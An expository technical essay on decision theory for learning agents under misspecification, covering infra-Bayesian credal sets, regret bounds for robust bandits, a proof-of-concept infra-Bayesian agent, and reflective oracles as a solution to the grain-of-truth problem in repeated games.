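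Independent draws are a poor description of an agent's experience. For observations that depend on the past, the best result Diffractor and Kosoy found in the literature is Cosma Shalizi's, which requires the environment to be ergodic. Roughly, this means that long-run averages settle down in the same way whatever happened early on, a condition that traps violate.

Even when the posterior converges, the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy can be a bad one to act on. Suppose a machine displays the result of a fair coin flip once a minute, and jams in one minute out of a hundred. The agent sees the flips and the jams whatever it does. Each minute it may also run a job on the machine, which earns 1 if the machine works and loses 1,000 if it jams. The agent has two hypotheses.

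| | Truth | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of a jam | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |
| Relative entropy from the truth, per minute | 0 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Value of running a job | −9.0 | +0.9 | −9.0 |

Hypothesis A is nearer, and after a day the odds in its favour are around $10^{14}$ to 1. The agent then runs a job every minute and loses 9 each time on average. Under hypothesis B it would have avoided the machine, and B's error about the coin would have done no harm, since no reward depends on the coin. Relative entropy measures errors by how much they worsen the forecast, which may differ from how much they worsen the decision. In many problems the agent's actions also determine what it observes, so which hypothesis is nearest depends on how the agent behaves.

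Learning theorists usually respond to misspecification with agnostic guarantees, which require no assumptions about the environment but ensure only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why this approach has not been extended far beyond supervised learning. Even in simple problems of repeated choice, the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, and with infinitely many policies, provably no such guarantee exists. In reinforcement learning, agnostic guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data.

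### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed, keeps a hypothesis class but lets each hypothesis leave parts of the environment unspecified. A world too complex to model may still have simple regularities. Diffractor and Kosoy give the example of a bit sequence in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may follow any pattern, even one that no program could compute. The agent can still learn the regularity and benefit from it.

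Such a hypothesis corresponds to a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those in which the regularity holds. A closed convex set of distributions is a credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, as opposed to the ordinary kind that a prior can express. To value a payoff $f$, the agent takes the worst case over the credal set $\Psi$, which gives the lower expectation

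$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f].$$

Requiring the set to be convex does not change the lower expectation, because the expectation under a mixture of two distributions lies between their separate expectations. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation, a rule known as maximin. Diffractor and Kosoy use the name Murphy for an imaginary adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment in the set.

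For the coin, the credal set might contain every way of generating flips in which the probability of heads stays between 1/3 and 2/3, even if it changes from flip to flip. The fair coin is now in the set. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads has a lower expectation of 33 cents, and so does a ticket on tails. The agent refuses both at 60 cents, however many heads it sees in a row. It also refuses both at 40 cents, although either would have earned 10 cents on average.

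### Why conditioning needs an offset

A Bayesian agent makes the same choices whether it plans ahead or waits for an observation before deciding. The expected value of a plan is a sum with one term for each possible observation, and the agent maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. Once it makes an observation, it can ignore the terms for the others. This doesn't work for an agent that maximises its worst-case expected value, because the minimum of a sum is generally not the sum of the minimums.

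Diffractor and Kosoy show the consequence with a small game. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, calls "heads" or "tails", and then receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in.

- In COPY, the reward is 1 if the call matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 after tails whatever the agent calls. After heads, calling "tails" earns 1 and calling "heads" earns 0.

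Four plans are possible without randomising.

| Call after heads | Call after tails | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to call "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent conditions each environment on that fact in the usual way. Heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so both remain. Calling "heads" earns 1 and "tails" earns 0 in COPY, and these payoffs are swapped in REVERSE HEADS. Each call has a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent and may call "heads", although the plan that includes this call guarantees only half as much as the best plan. That choice would conflict with its earlier plan, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency.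 Randomising does not remove this inconsistency. The best random plan calls "heads" a quarter of the time after heads and guarantees 0.625, but an agent that has conditioned on heads would prefer to call "heads" half the time, which lowers the guarantee to 0.5.

The agent went wrong by forgetting what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. By calling "tails" there, it would have secured 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. REVERSE HEADS is therefore the environment the agent has to worry about. Adding these amounts to what each call earns after heads gives

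- calling "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so 0.25 at worst;
- calling "tails": 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so 0.5 at worst.

The agent calls "tails", as it had planned.

To carry these amounts along, infra-Bayesianism replaces each distribution with an affine measure, a pair that consists of a scaled distribution $\lambda\mu$ and an offset $b$. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the version with $\lambda, b \ge 0$. The pair values a payoff $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. Let $L$ be 1 on the histories that agree with the new observation and 0 on the rest, and let $g$ be the total return that the agent's policy earns on each history. The update is

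$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The first part drops the branches that the observation has ruled out, as Bayes' rule does. The second moves their value into the offset. In the game, COPY ends up with scale 0.5 and offset 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with scale 0.5 and offset 0.25. A final step shifts and rescales every pair in the same way, which does not change the ranking of the calls. It gives a payoff that is always 0 a lower expectation of 0, and one that is always 1 a lower expectation of 1. In the game, both scales become 1, and the offset becomes 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS.

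If the set contains a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. If it contains more than one, the new beliefs depend on $g$, and so on what the agent wants and what it would have done in situations that never arose. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same prior and history may therefore hold different beliefs if their goals differ, whereas two Bayesian agents would hold the same ones. An infra-Bayesian agent's world-model thus mixes predictions with a record of value from other branches. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions.

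### What the agent can learn

A credal set is of little use if the agent must know the right one in advance, so the theorems on learning concern a class of partial hypotheses, one of which is true. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, framed the problem as a bandit, a game in which the learner repeatedly pulls one of several arms. A hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to each arm $x$. In every round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome $y$ drawn from that distribution and collects the reward $r(x,y)$. The adversary can change its choice from round to round and react to the learner's past behaviour.

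It would be hopeless to compare the learner with someone who foresees the adversary's choices. The comparison is with a player who knows the true hypothesis $h^*$ and nothing more. Such a player can guarantee itself, per round,

$$V^* = \max_{x}\min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad\text{and the regret is}\qquad R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the learner may never be able to predict the outcomes, but its average reward eventually reaches at least $V^*$. Kosoy gave an algorithm for certain classes, loosely analogous to ordinary bandits with linear rewards, and proved an upper bound on its regret.

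*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this to a general theory. It defines a quantity that measures how much regret a learner must risk among the hypotheses it cannot yet tell apart from its current estimate. If this quantity shrinks at least as fast as some power of the distance between hypotheses, and the learner can estimate well enough, the regret is at most of order $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1. No algorithm achieves such a bound if the quantity shrinks more slowly than every power. For robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary picks each transition from a set, the paper's regret bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$ in the number of episodes, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for the best earlier bound. Ignoring constants, the new bound over a million episodes is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000.

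Appel and Kosoy's estimator shows how learning partial hypotheses differs from Bayesian updating. Suppose a true hypothesis says only that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The actual average is 0.8, and the learner keeps forecasting 0.9. Testing the forecast against the hypothesis never corrects it, because 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, but the learner overestimates the average reward in every round. The estimator therefore runs a betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis, plus a pessimist who profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecasts. It sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can then win for long, which bounds both how far the forecasts conflict with a true hypothesis and how far they exceed the actual rewards.

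Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time. Kosoy and Pathak do, for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating an arm to its average outcome. Their simplest algorithm keeps an initially small ellipsoid of outcomes that it treats as possible. It pulls the arm whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best, repeats this for a block of rounds, and averages the results. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The algorithm is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it. It never needs to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't.

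This version has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. A refined version reaches $\sqrt{T}$, which is optimal up to such factors, and runs in polynomial time. But Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they very probably have no efficient algorithm.

None of this removes the danger of traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) pairs an environment like Leike and Hutter's, where the first action determines all later rewards, with its mirror image. No policy has low regret in both. An ordinary environment is a partial hypothesis that leaves nothing unspecified, so any class of partial hypotheses that includes this pair is also unlearnable. Bandits and episodic problems avoid traps because each round or episode starts afresh. In both, the agent is also separate from its environment.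 Kosoy's later infra-Bayesian physicalism attempts to remove that separation.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and presented it at a 2026 workshop. It handles only stateless problems, where an action affects only the current reward. The agent stores just the corner points of its set of affine measures, which is enough because the update is linear and creates no new corners. When they gave the agent a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

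In Aryal and colleagues' first test of Knightian uncertainty, one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities anew at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some choose the first arm and may average only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second arm. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals do not supply, but it doesn't show that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

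In the trap bandit, the agent has to learn which of two arms pays better. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world may also be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have priors over both. Some are greedy, always taking the action that looks best, and others use Thompson sampling.

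| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

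The regrets in risky worlds are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 pulls. With those figures, each pull of the trapped arm adds an average of 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls that arm once in its median run, before it knows which arm is which. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior pulls that arm more than 60 times, because each pull that goes well makes the agent more confident that the world is safe, until a catastrophe shows that it isn't.

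The infra-Bayesian advantage in this experiment comes from cases where the designer is confident and mistaken about the danger. Once a greedy Bayesian agent knows which arm pays better, it values that arm at $0.7 - 10\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is its probability that the world is risky, and the other arm at 0.3. It therefore avoids the trap whenever $\alpha$ is above 4%. A designer who was unsure about the danger and set the prior at 10% would have got much the same protection from an ordinary Bayesian agent.

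The infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowers its reward in mostly safe worlds. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls out of 100. Pulling that arm more would not help, because it behaves identically in safe and risky worlds and so gives the agent no evidence about the trap. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same problem.

The last test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled or not filled an opaque box according to what it expects the agent to do. Here a transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$ and the predictor has accuracy $\alpha$. The predictor reads the agent's policy and fills the box with probability $p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)$, so the expected reward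 is

$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)\big] + (1-p).$$

Each unit of $p$ adds $20\alpha - 11$ to the expected payoff, so one-boxing is optimal when the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and two-boxing is optimal when it is below. The agent chose accordingly. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes at every accuracy, because its choice can no longer affect their contents.

We learn little about misspecification from this result, because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and has nothing to learn. Any agent that compared whole policies by this formula would do the same. Diffractor and Kosoy treat such problems more distinctively, using a credal set that contains one environment for each prediction the predictor might have made. If the agent ever acts against the prediction built into its environment, it enters "Nirvana" and receives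 an infinite reward, or in another version the maximum reward forever. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, which is always one whose prediction is correct. The agent therefore evaluates each policy as though the predictor had foreseen it, even though no single environment in the set depends on its policy.

### Too much caution, and the prior again

A common first objection to maximin is that the world is not adversarial. An agent that prepares for the worst member of a wide credal set gives up ordinary gains, as in the trap bandit example. If the set contains every distribution, all actions have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

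Appel and Kosoy reply that worst-case reasoning applies only to what the agent cannot learn. Several hypotheses in the class can be true at once, some more specific than others, and an agent with low regret on every hypothesis must do about as well as the most favourable true one allows. Suppose the class in the interval bandit also contained the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with probability at least 0.65. If that hypothesis is true, low regret requires an average reward of about 0.65 in the long run, so pulling the second arm for a guaranteed 0.4 is no longer good enough.

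I find this reply convincing for the theorems, but it does not cover the agent that Aryal and colleagues built.

The agent could not learn anything more specific about the intervals because its class contained no such hypothesis, and it never explored in the trap bandit. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time, while the algorithms in the theorems explore enough to bring the average regret down to zero. An agent can explore that much in a bandit because no single pull ends the game.

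A deeper objection is that choosing a credal set brings back the problem of choosing a prior. Someone has to decide that the coin's probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and a range of 0.55 to 0.8 would exclude the truth, just as the two original hypotheses did. Kosoy and Pathak state explicitly that their class must contain a true hypothesis. Infra-Bayesian agents may also put ordinary prior weights on their partial hypotheses, and those weights need justification too.

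The defence is that a partial hypothesis assumes much less. A precise hypothesis is true only if it gets the probability of every observation right, whereas a partial one need only be right about the regularity it describes. A small agent can therefore hold true partial hypotheses about a world far larger than itself. Widening the set makes it more likely to contain the truth, but it also weakens the guarantee. If the coin's range is $\tfrac12 \pm d$, the agent values a one-dollar ticket at $\tfrac12 - d$ dollars. Data can guide the choice of $d$ to some extent. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring credal sets from several training sets, using the differences between them as evidence of how much the source of the data varies. This still assumes that future variation will resemble past variation. Infra-Bayesianism makes realizability a much weaker assumption, but its guarantees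 still depend on it.

### Ignorance or death

Credal sets also offer a new way to interpret the probability that goes missing in Solomonoff's theory when programs stop printing. Suppose that after a certain history a semimeasure $\nu$ gives 0.5 to a next bit of 0 and 0.3 to a next bit of 1. The missing 0.2 can be read as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument for that reading and consider it equally natural to treat the 0.2 as total ignorance. If it is ignorance, the probability that the next bit is 0 lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

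In general, they associate $\nu$ with the credal set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does, which they call its core. The missing probability may go to any continuation of the history at which it disappeared. To value a payoff $f$ they use the Choquet integral, a form of integration for set functions that do not add up as probabilities do. For these semimeasures and bounded payoffs, it equals the lower expectation over the core:

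$$\oint f\,d\nu = \min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)} \int f\,dp.$$

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the two readings give AIXI the same values, because the worst continuation is reward 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The standard AIXI agent is therefore already a maximin agent with respect to the missing probability.

With other rewards, the two readings can favor different policies. Wyeth and Hutter describe a perilous environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of one half that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is the lowest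 possible reward, 1 per step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy. When all rewards are negative, an agent will seek death if death means no further losses, a result that Wyeth and Hutter credit to earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter. Under the ignorance reading, the missing probability stands for the worst possible losses, so the agent has no such motive.

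Wyeth and Hutter want to let AIXI pursue goals other than a sum of rewards, which requires deciding what a history that breaks off is worth. The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate a non-negative, continuous utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the resulting optimal value from below. This can fail under the death reading. But they concede that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst about it. One could instead look for a principled way to divide the missing probability among the continuations, as Solomonoff did when he rescaled the forecasts to add up to 1.

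## Agents that predict each other, and reflective oracles

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the hypothesis class small and lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world. Another way to restore realizability is to enlarge the class until it contains the agent itself and other agents like it. Adding programs is not enough, because AIXI already considers every computable world but is itself uncomputable. If we gave its hypotheses more computing power, the agent that reasons about them would need even more.

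### A program that contradicts its own prediction

No program can predict the output of every program. If one could, we could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own source code and outputs the opposite of the prediction, so the prediction would be false. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code. If the second program instead tries to predict itself by running a copy of itself, it never finishes, because each copy runs another copy.

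Two agents can run into the same problem when each is only trying to win. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and access to each other's source code. If player 1 chooses heads and player 2 predicts this, player 2 chooses tails. But if player 1 predicts that, it also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. Giving both players a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, does not help. Each player can then predict ordinary programs, but its opponent is no longer an ordinary program because it has the oracle too.

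Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. However, this theory starts from a list of the players, whereas a Bayesian agent has only hypotheses about its environment, which must account for other agents in the same way as for rocks and clouds. It is also not obvious why a Bayesian agent should play an equilibrium strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, if its opponent has mostly chosen rock, it will choose paper rather than randomise.

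### The grain-of-truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which Bayesian players reach equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows its own payoffs, has private beliefs about the others' strategies, and plays a best response to those beliefs. The condition is that the beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They prove that the players then eventually predict the game accurately, through the merging of opinions, and that their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

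The condition is hard to satisfy for all players at once. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the class of policies that each player thinks the others might follow. A player chooses a prior over $\mathcal{P}$ and works out the best response to it. The other players' beliefs contain a grain of truth only if that best response is in $\mathcal{P}$. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to priors over that class.

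In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small class of policies contains a best response to any prior over the class. Each policy $g_t$ in it cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Against an unknown policy of this kind, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. Once either player defects, both defect forever, so the best response is also some $g_t$. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside the class.

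The obvious large classes of policies fail too. There are uncountably many policies, so no prior can give each of them positive probability. The computable policies are countable, but the best response to a prior over all of them is in general uncomputable, for the same kind of reason that AIXI is uncomputable.

### Two impossibility results

For years the main results on the problem were negative. Theorems that John Nachbar published in 1997 and 2005 imply that, in games like matching pennies, no class can meet all four conditions listed in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024).

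- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class stays closed under simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- **Purity:** every randomising policy in the class has a deterministic companion there, which takes only actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player has an approximately best response in the class.

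Matching pennies shows how they conflict. Suppose player 1 has an exact best response in the class. If it randomises, both actions must be equally good, so its deterministic companion is also a best response. By symmetry, player 2 may use the policy that works out the companion's choice and always makes the opposite one. Player 1 then loses every round, even though, by learnability, it comes to predict player 2's choices. It could use those predictions to win, so its policy is not a best response, which contradicts the assumption.

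Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another negative result in 2001, using matching pennies with a small random number from a continuous distribution added to each payoff. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and the added numbers make the probability of such a tie zero. The players therefore act deterministically. Either they fail to predict each other, or one of them fails to exploit a prediction, so they never converge to equilibrium.

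### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's solution to the contradiction is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. A query is a pair $(M, p)$, where $M$ is a program that may flip coins and $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Write $M^O$ for the program running with access to the oracle $O$. If $M^O$ is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy

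$$\Pr(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad \Pr(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random, independently on each call.

This small freedom is enough to handle the contrary program. Let $M$ query the oracle on $(M, \tfrac12)$ and output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

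- If $q$ is below 1/2, $M$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 1, so $q = 1$, a contradiction.
- If $q$ is above 1/2, $M$ outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 0, so $q = 0$, also a contradiction.
- If $q = 1/2$, $M$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The query is at its threshold, and the oracle may answer at random.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to this query with probability 0.5. If the program used the threshold 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.7.

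A program might also search for its exact output probability in order to contradict it. It can get arbitrarily close by binary search, raising $p$ after each answer of 1 and lowering it after each 0. But at the exact value the oracle's answers may be random, so the program can never confirm that it has found that value.

The oracle has more freedom when a program may run forever. Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, it switches from 1 to 0 at a single cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7, which amounts to dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. This is a third way to treat Solomonoff's missing probability, besides interpreting it as death or as ignorance.

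### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle has to answer infinitely many queries consistently, and many of the programs it describes depend on its answers. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible. A table can list, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1 and, for each program, the probability that the program outputs 1. From any such table we can compute corrected tables.

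- For a program, look at its first step. If it halts, its output settles the entry. If it flips a coin or calls the oracle, its entry becomes the average of the entries for the states it may reach next, weighted by their probabilities in the old table.
- For a query, the entry becomes 1 if the program's old probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.

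A table that is one of its own corrections describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists, provided the set of permitted corrections is convex. Letting the oracle randomise makes the set convex. For the contrary program, we can graph the answer the oracle must give against the probability $q$ with which it now answers 1. The graph is at 1 for $q$ below 1/2 and at 0 above, so it jumps over the diagonal, where the two would be equal. If the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1 when $q$ is 1/2, the graph includes a vertical segment there, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

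The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a method, which shows that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The algorithm lists all queries and searches a tree of partial oracles. At level $k$, a partial oracle covers the first $k$ queries and gives each answer probability as a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The algorithm runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks whether the outputs so far violate the oracle's rules. If they don't, it extends the partial oracle to the next level. If no extension passes the check, it backtracks.

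The search never gets permanently stuck, because a true reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass every check. Each level has finitely many options, so the algorithm revises it only finitely many times and the answers converge. As with Solomonoff's forecasts, there is no signal when a given answer has stopped changing. The search space is also enormous, with over $10^{30}$ possible partial oracles for the first ten queries alone.

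Leike and colleagues also prove that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. If one could, a program could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself, and then do the opposite.

### How an agent uses the oracle

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs only one query to choose between them. Let $W(a)$ be a program that simulates what would happen if the agent took action $a$, and let $u$ be the utility of the outcome, between 0 and 1. Define a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

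$$\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}.$$

$E$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle with $(E, \tfrac12)$ and takes the action it returns. If both actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, which doesn't lower the agent's expected utility.

The simulated world may contain other agents that choose in the same way. This causes no infinite regress, because each agent calls the oracle once about $E$ instead of running $E$. It then acts, so it is certain to finish.

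In matching pennies, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the players choose heads, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. For player 1, heads is worth $s_2$ and tails $1 - s_2$, so its program $E_1$ outputs 1 with probability $s_2$. For player 2, the values are the other way round, and $E_2$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - s_1$. If $s_2$ were above 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails and $s_2$ would be 0. Every other case leads to a similar contradiction except $s_1 = s_2 = 1/2$, the Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, not from an instruction in either player's program to flip a coin.

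Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. Each agent treats the others as an ordinary part of its environment, so the theory no longer needs a list of players.

### A class that contains its own best responses

These agents play a single round and don't learn. To solve the grain-of-truth problem, fix a reflective oracle $O$ and let $\mathcal{P}^O$ be the class of policies that programs with access to $O$ can compute. This class includes every computable policy. If a program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability, so every program yields a proper policy.

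Leike and colleagues define a class of environments in the same way and give each a prior weight, for instance one that favours short programs. The resulting Bayesian mixture, once the oracle has completed it, is itself an environment in the class. The optimal policy for any environment in the class is also computable with $O$. AIXI is not limit-computable because of exact ties between actions, but here a single query breaks the tie. This gives a reflective version of AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds that contain other, equally powerful agents.

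To represent uncertainty about an opponent, Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy $\zeta$ in $\mathcal{P}^O$ that dominates the class. This means that for every $\pi$ in the class there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $\zeta$ gives every sequence of actions at least $c$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. A player that predicts its opponent with $\zeta$ will therefore learn any policy in the class. If the prior weights sum to 1, $\zeta$ can be the weighted average of all the policies. Simplicity priors often sum to less, and a forecast then requires dividing by a total that no program can compute directly. The program for $\zeta$ solves this through self-reference, which had made the contrary program fail. It asks the oracle about its own completed probabilities and divides by those.

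Suppose every player in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game believes that the others follow $\zeta$ and plays a best response. Each best response is in $\mathcal{P}^O$, so all the beliefs contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues can then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, play from some time on closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy. In matching pennies, if the players care almost only about the next round, they eventually choose heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian always has a deterministic best response and so never needs to randomise.

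Leike and colleagues had already announced a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem in 2016 and stated that convergence in repeated games followed immediately. According to the later paper, they did not formulate or prove the solution fully correctly. They had not constructed the policy class explicitly or proved that it met the theorem's conditions. They also wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so they are partly correcting their own work.

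Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the new class because the class violates purity. Given a numbered list of all programs, $\mathcal{P}^O$ contains a contrary policy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle for what program number $t" would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class has a number on the list, and at the step with that number it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes. The contrary policy therefore lacks the deterministic companion that purity requires.

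Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young by pointing out that their own class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The way the oracle completes programs that don't halt also influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is sound, but it shows how much the result depends on exact ties. The theorem covers payoffs rounded to any finite number of digits, but a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution will almost certainly fall outside it.

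### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always chooses heads, so player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and player 2 wins 1/3. Player 1 could win every round by always choosing heads, and player 2 could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior, under which any deviation from its current strategy probably leads to reward 0 forever, so neither experiments. A player who knew the rules could not believe this, because choosing at random wins half the rounds on average against any opponent.

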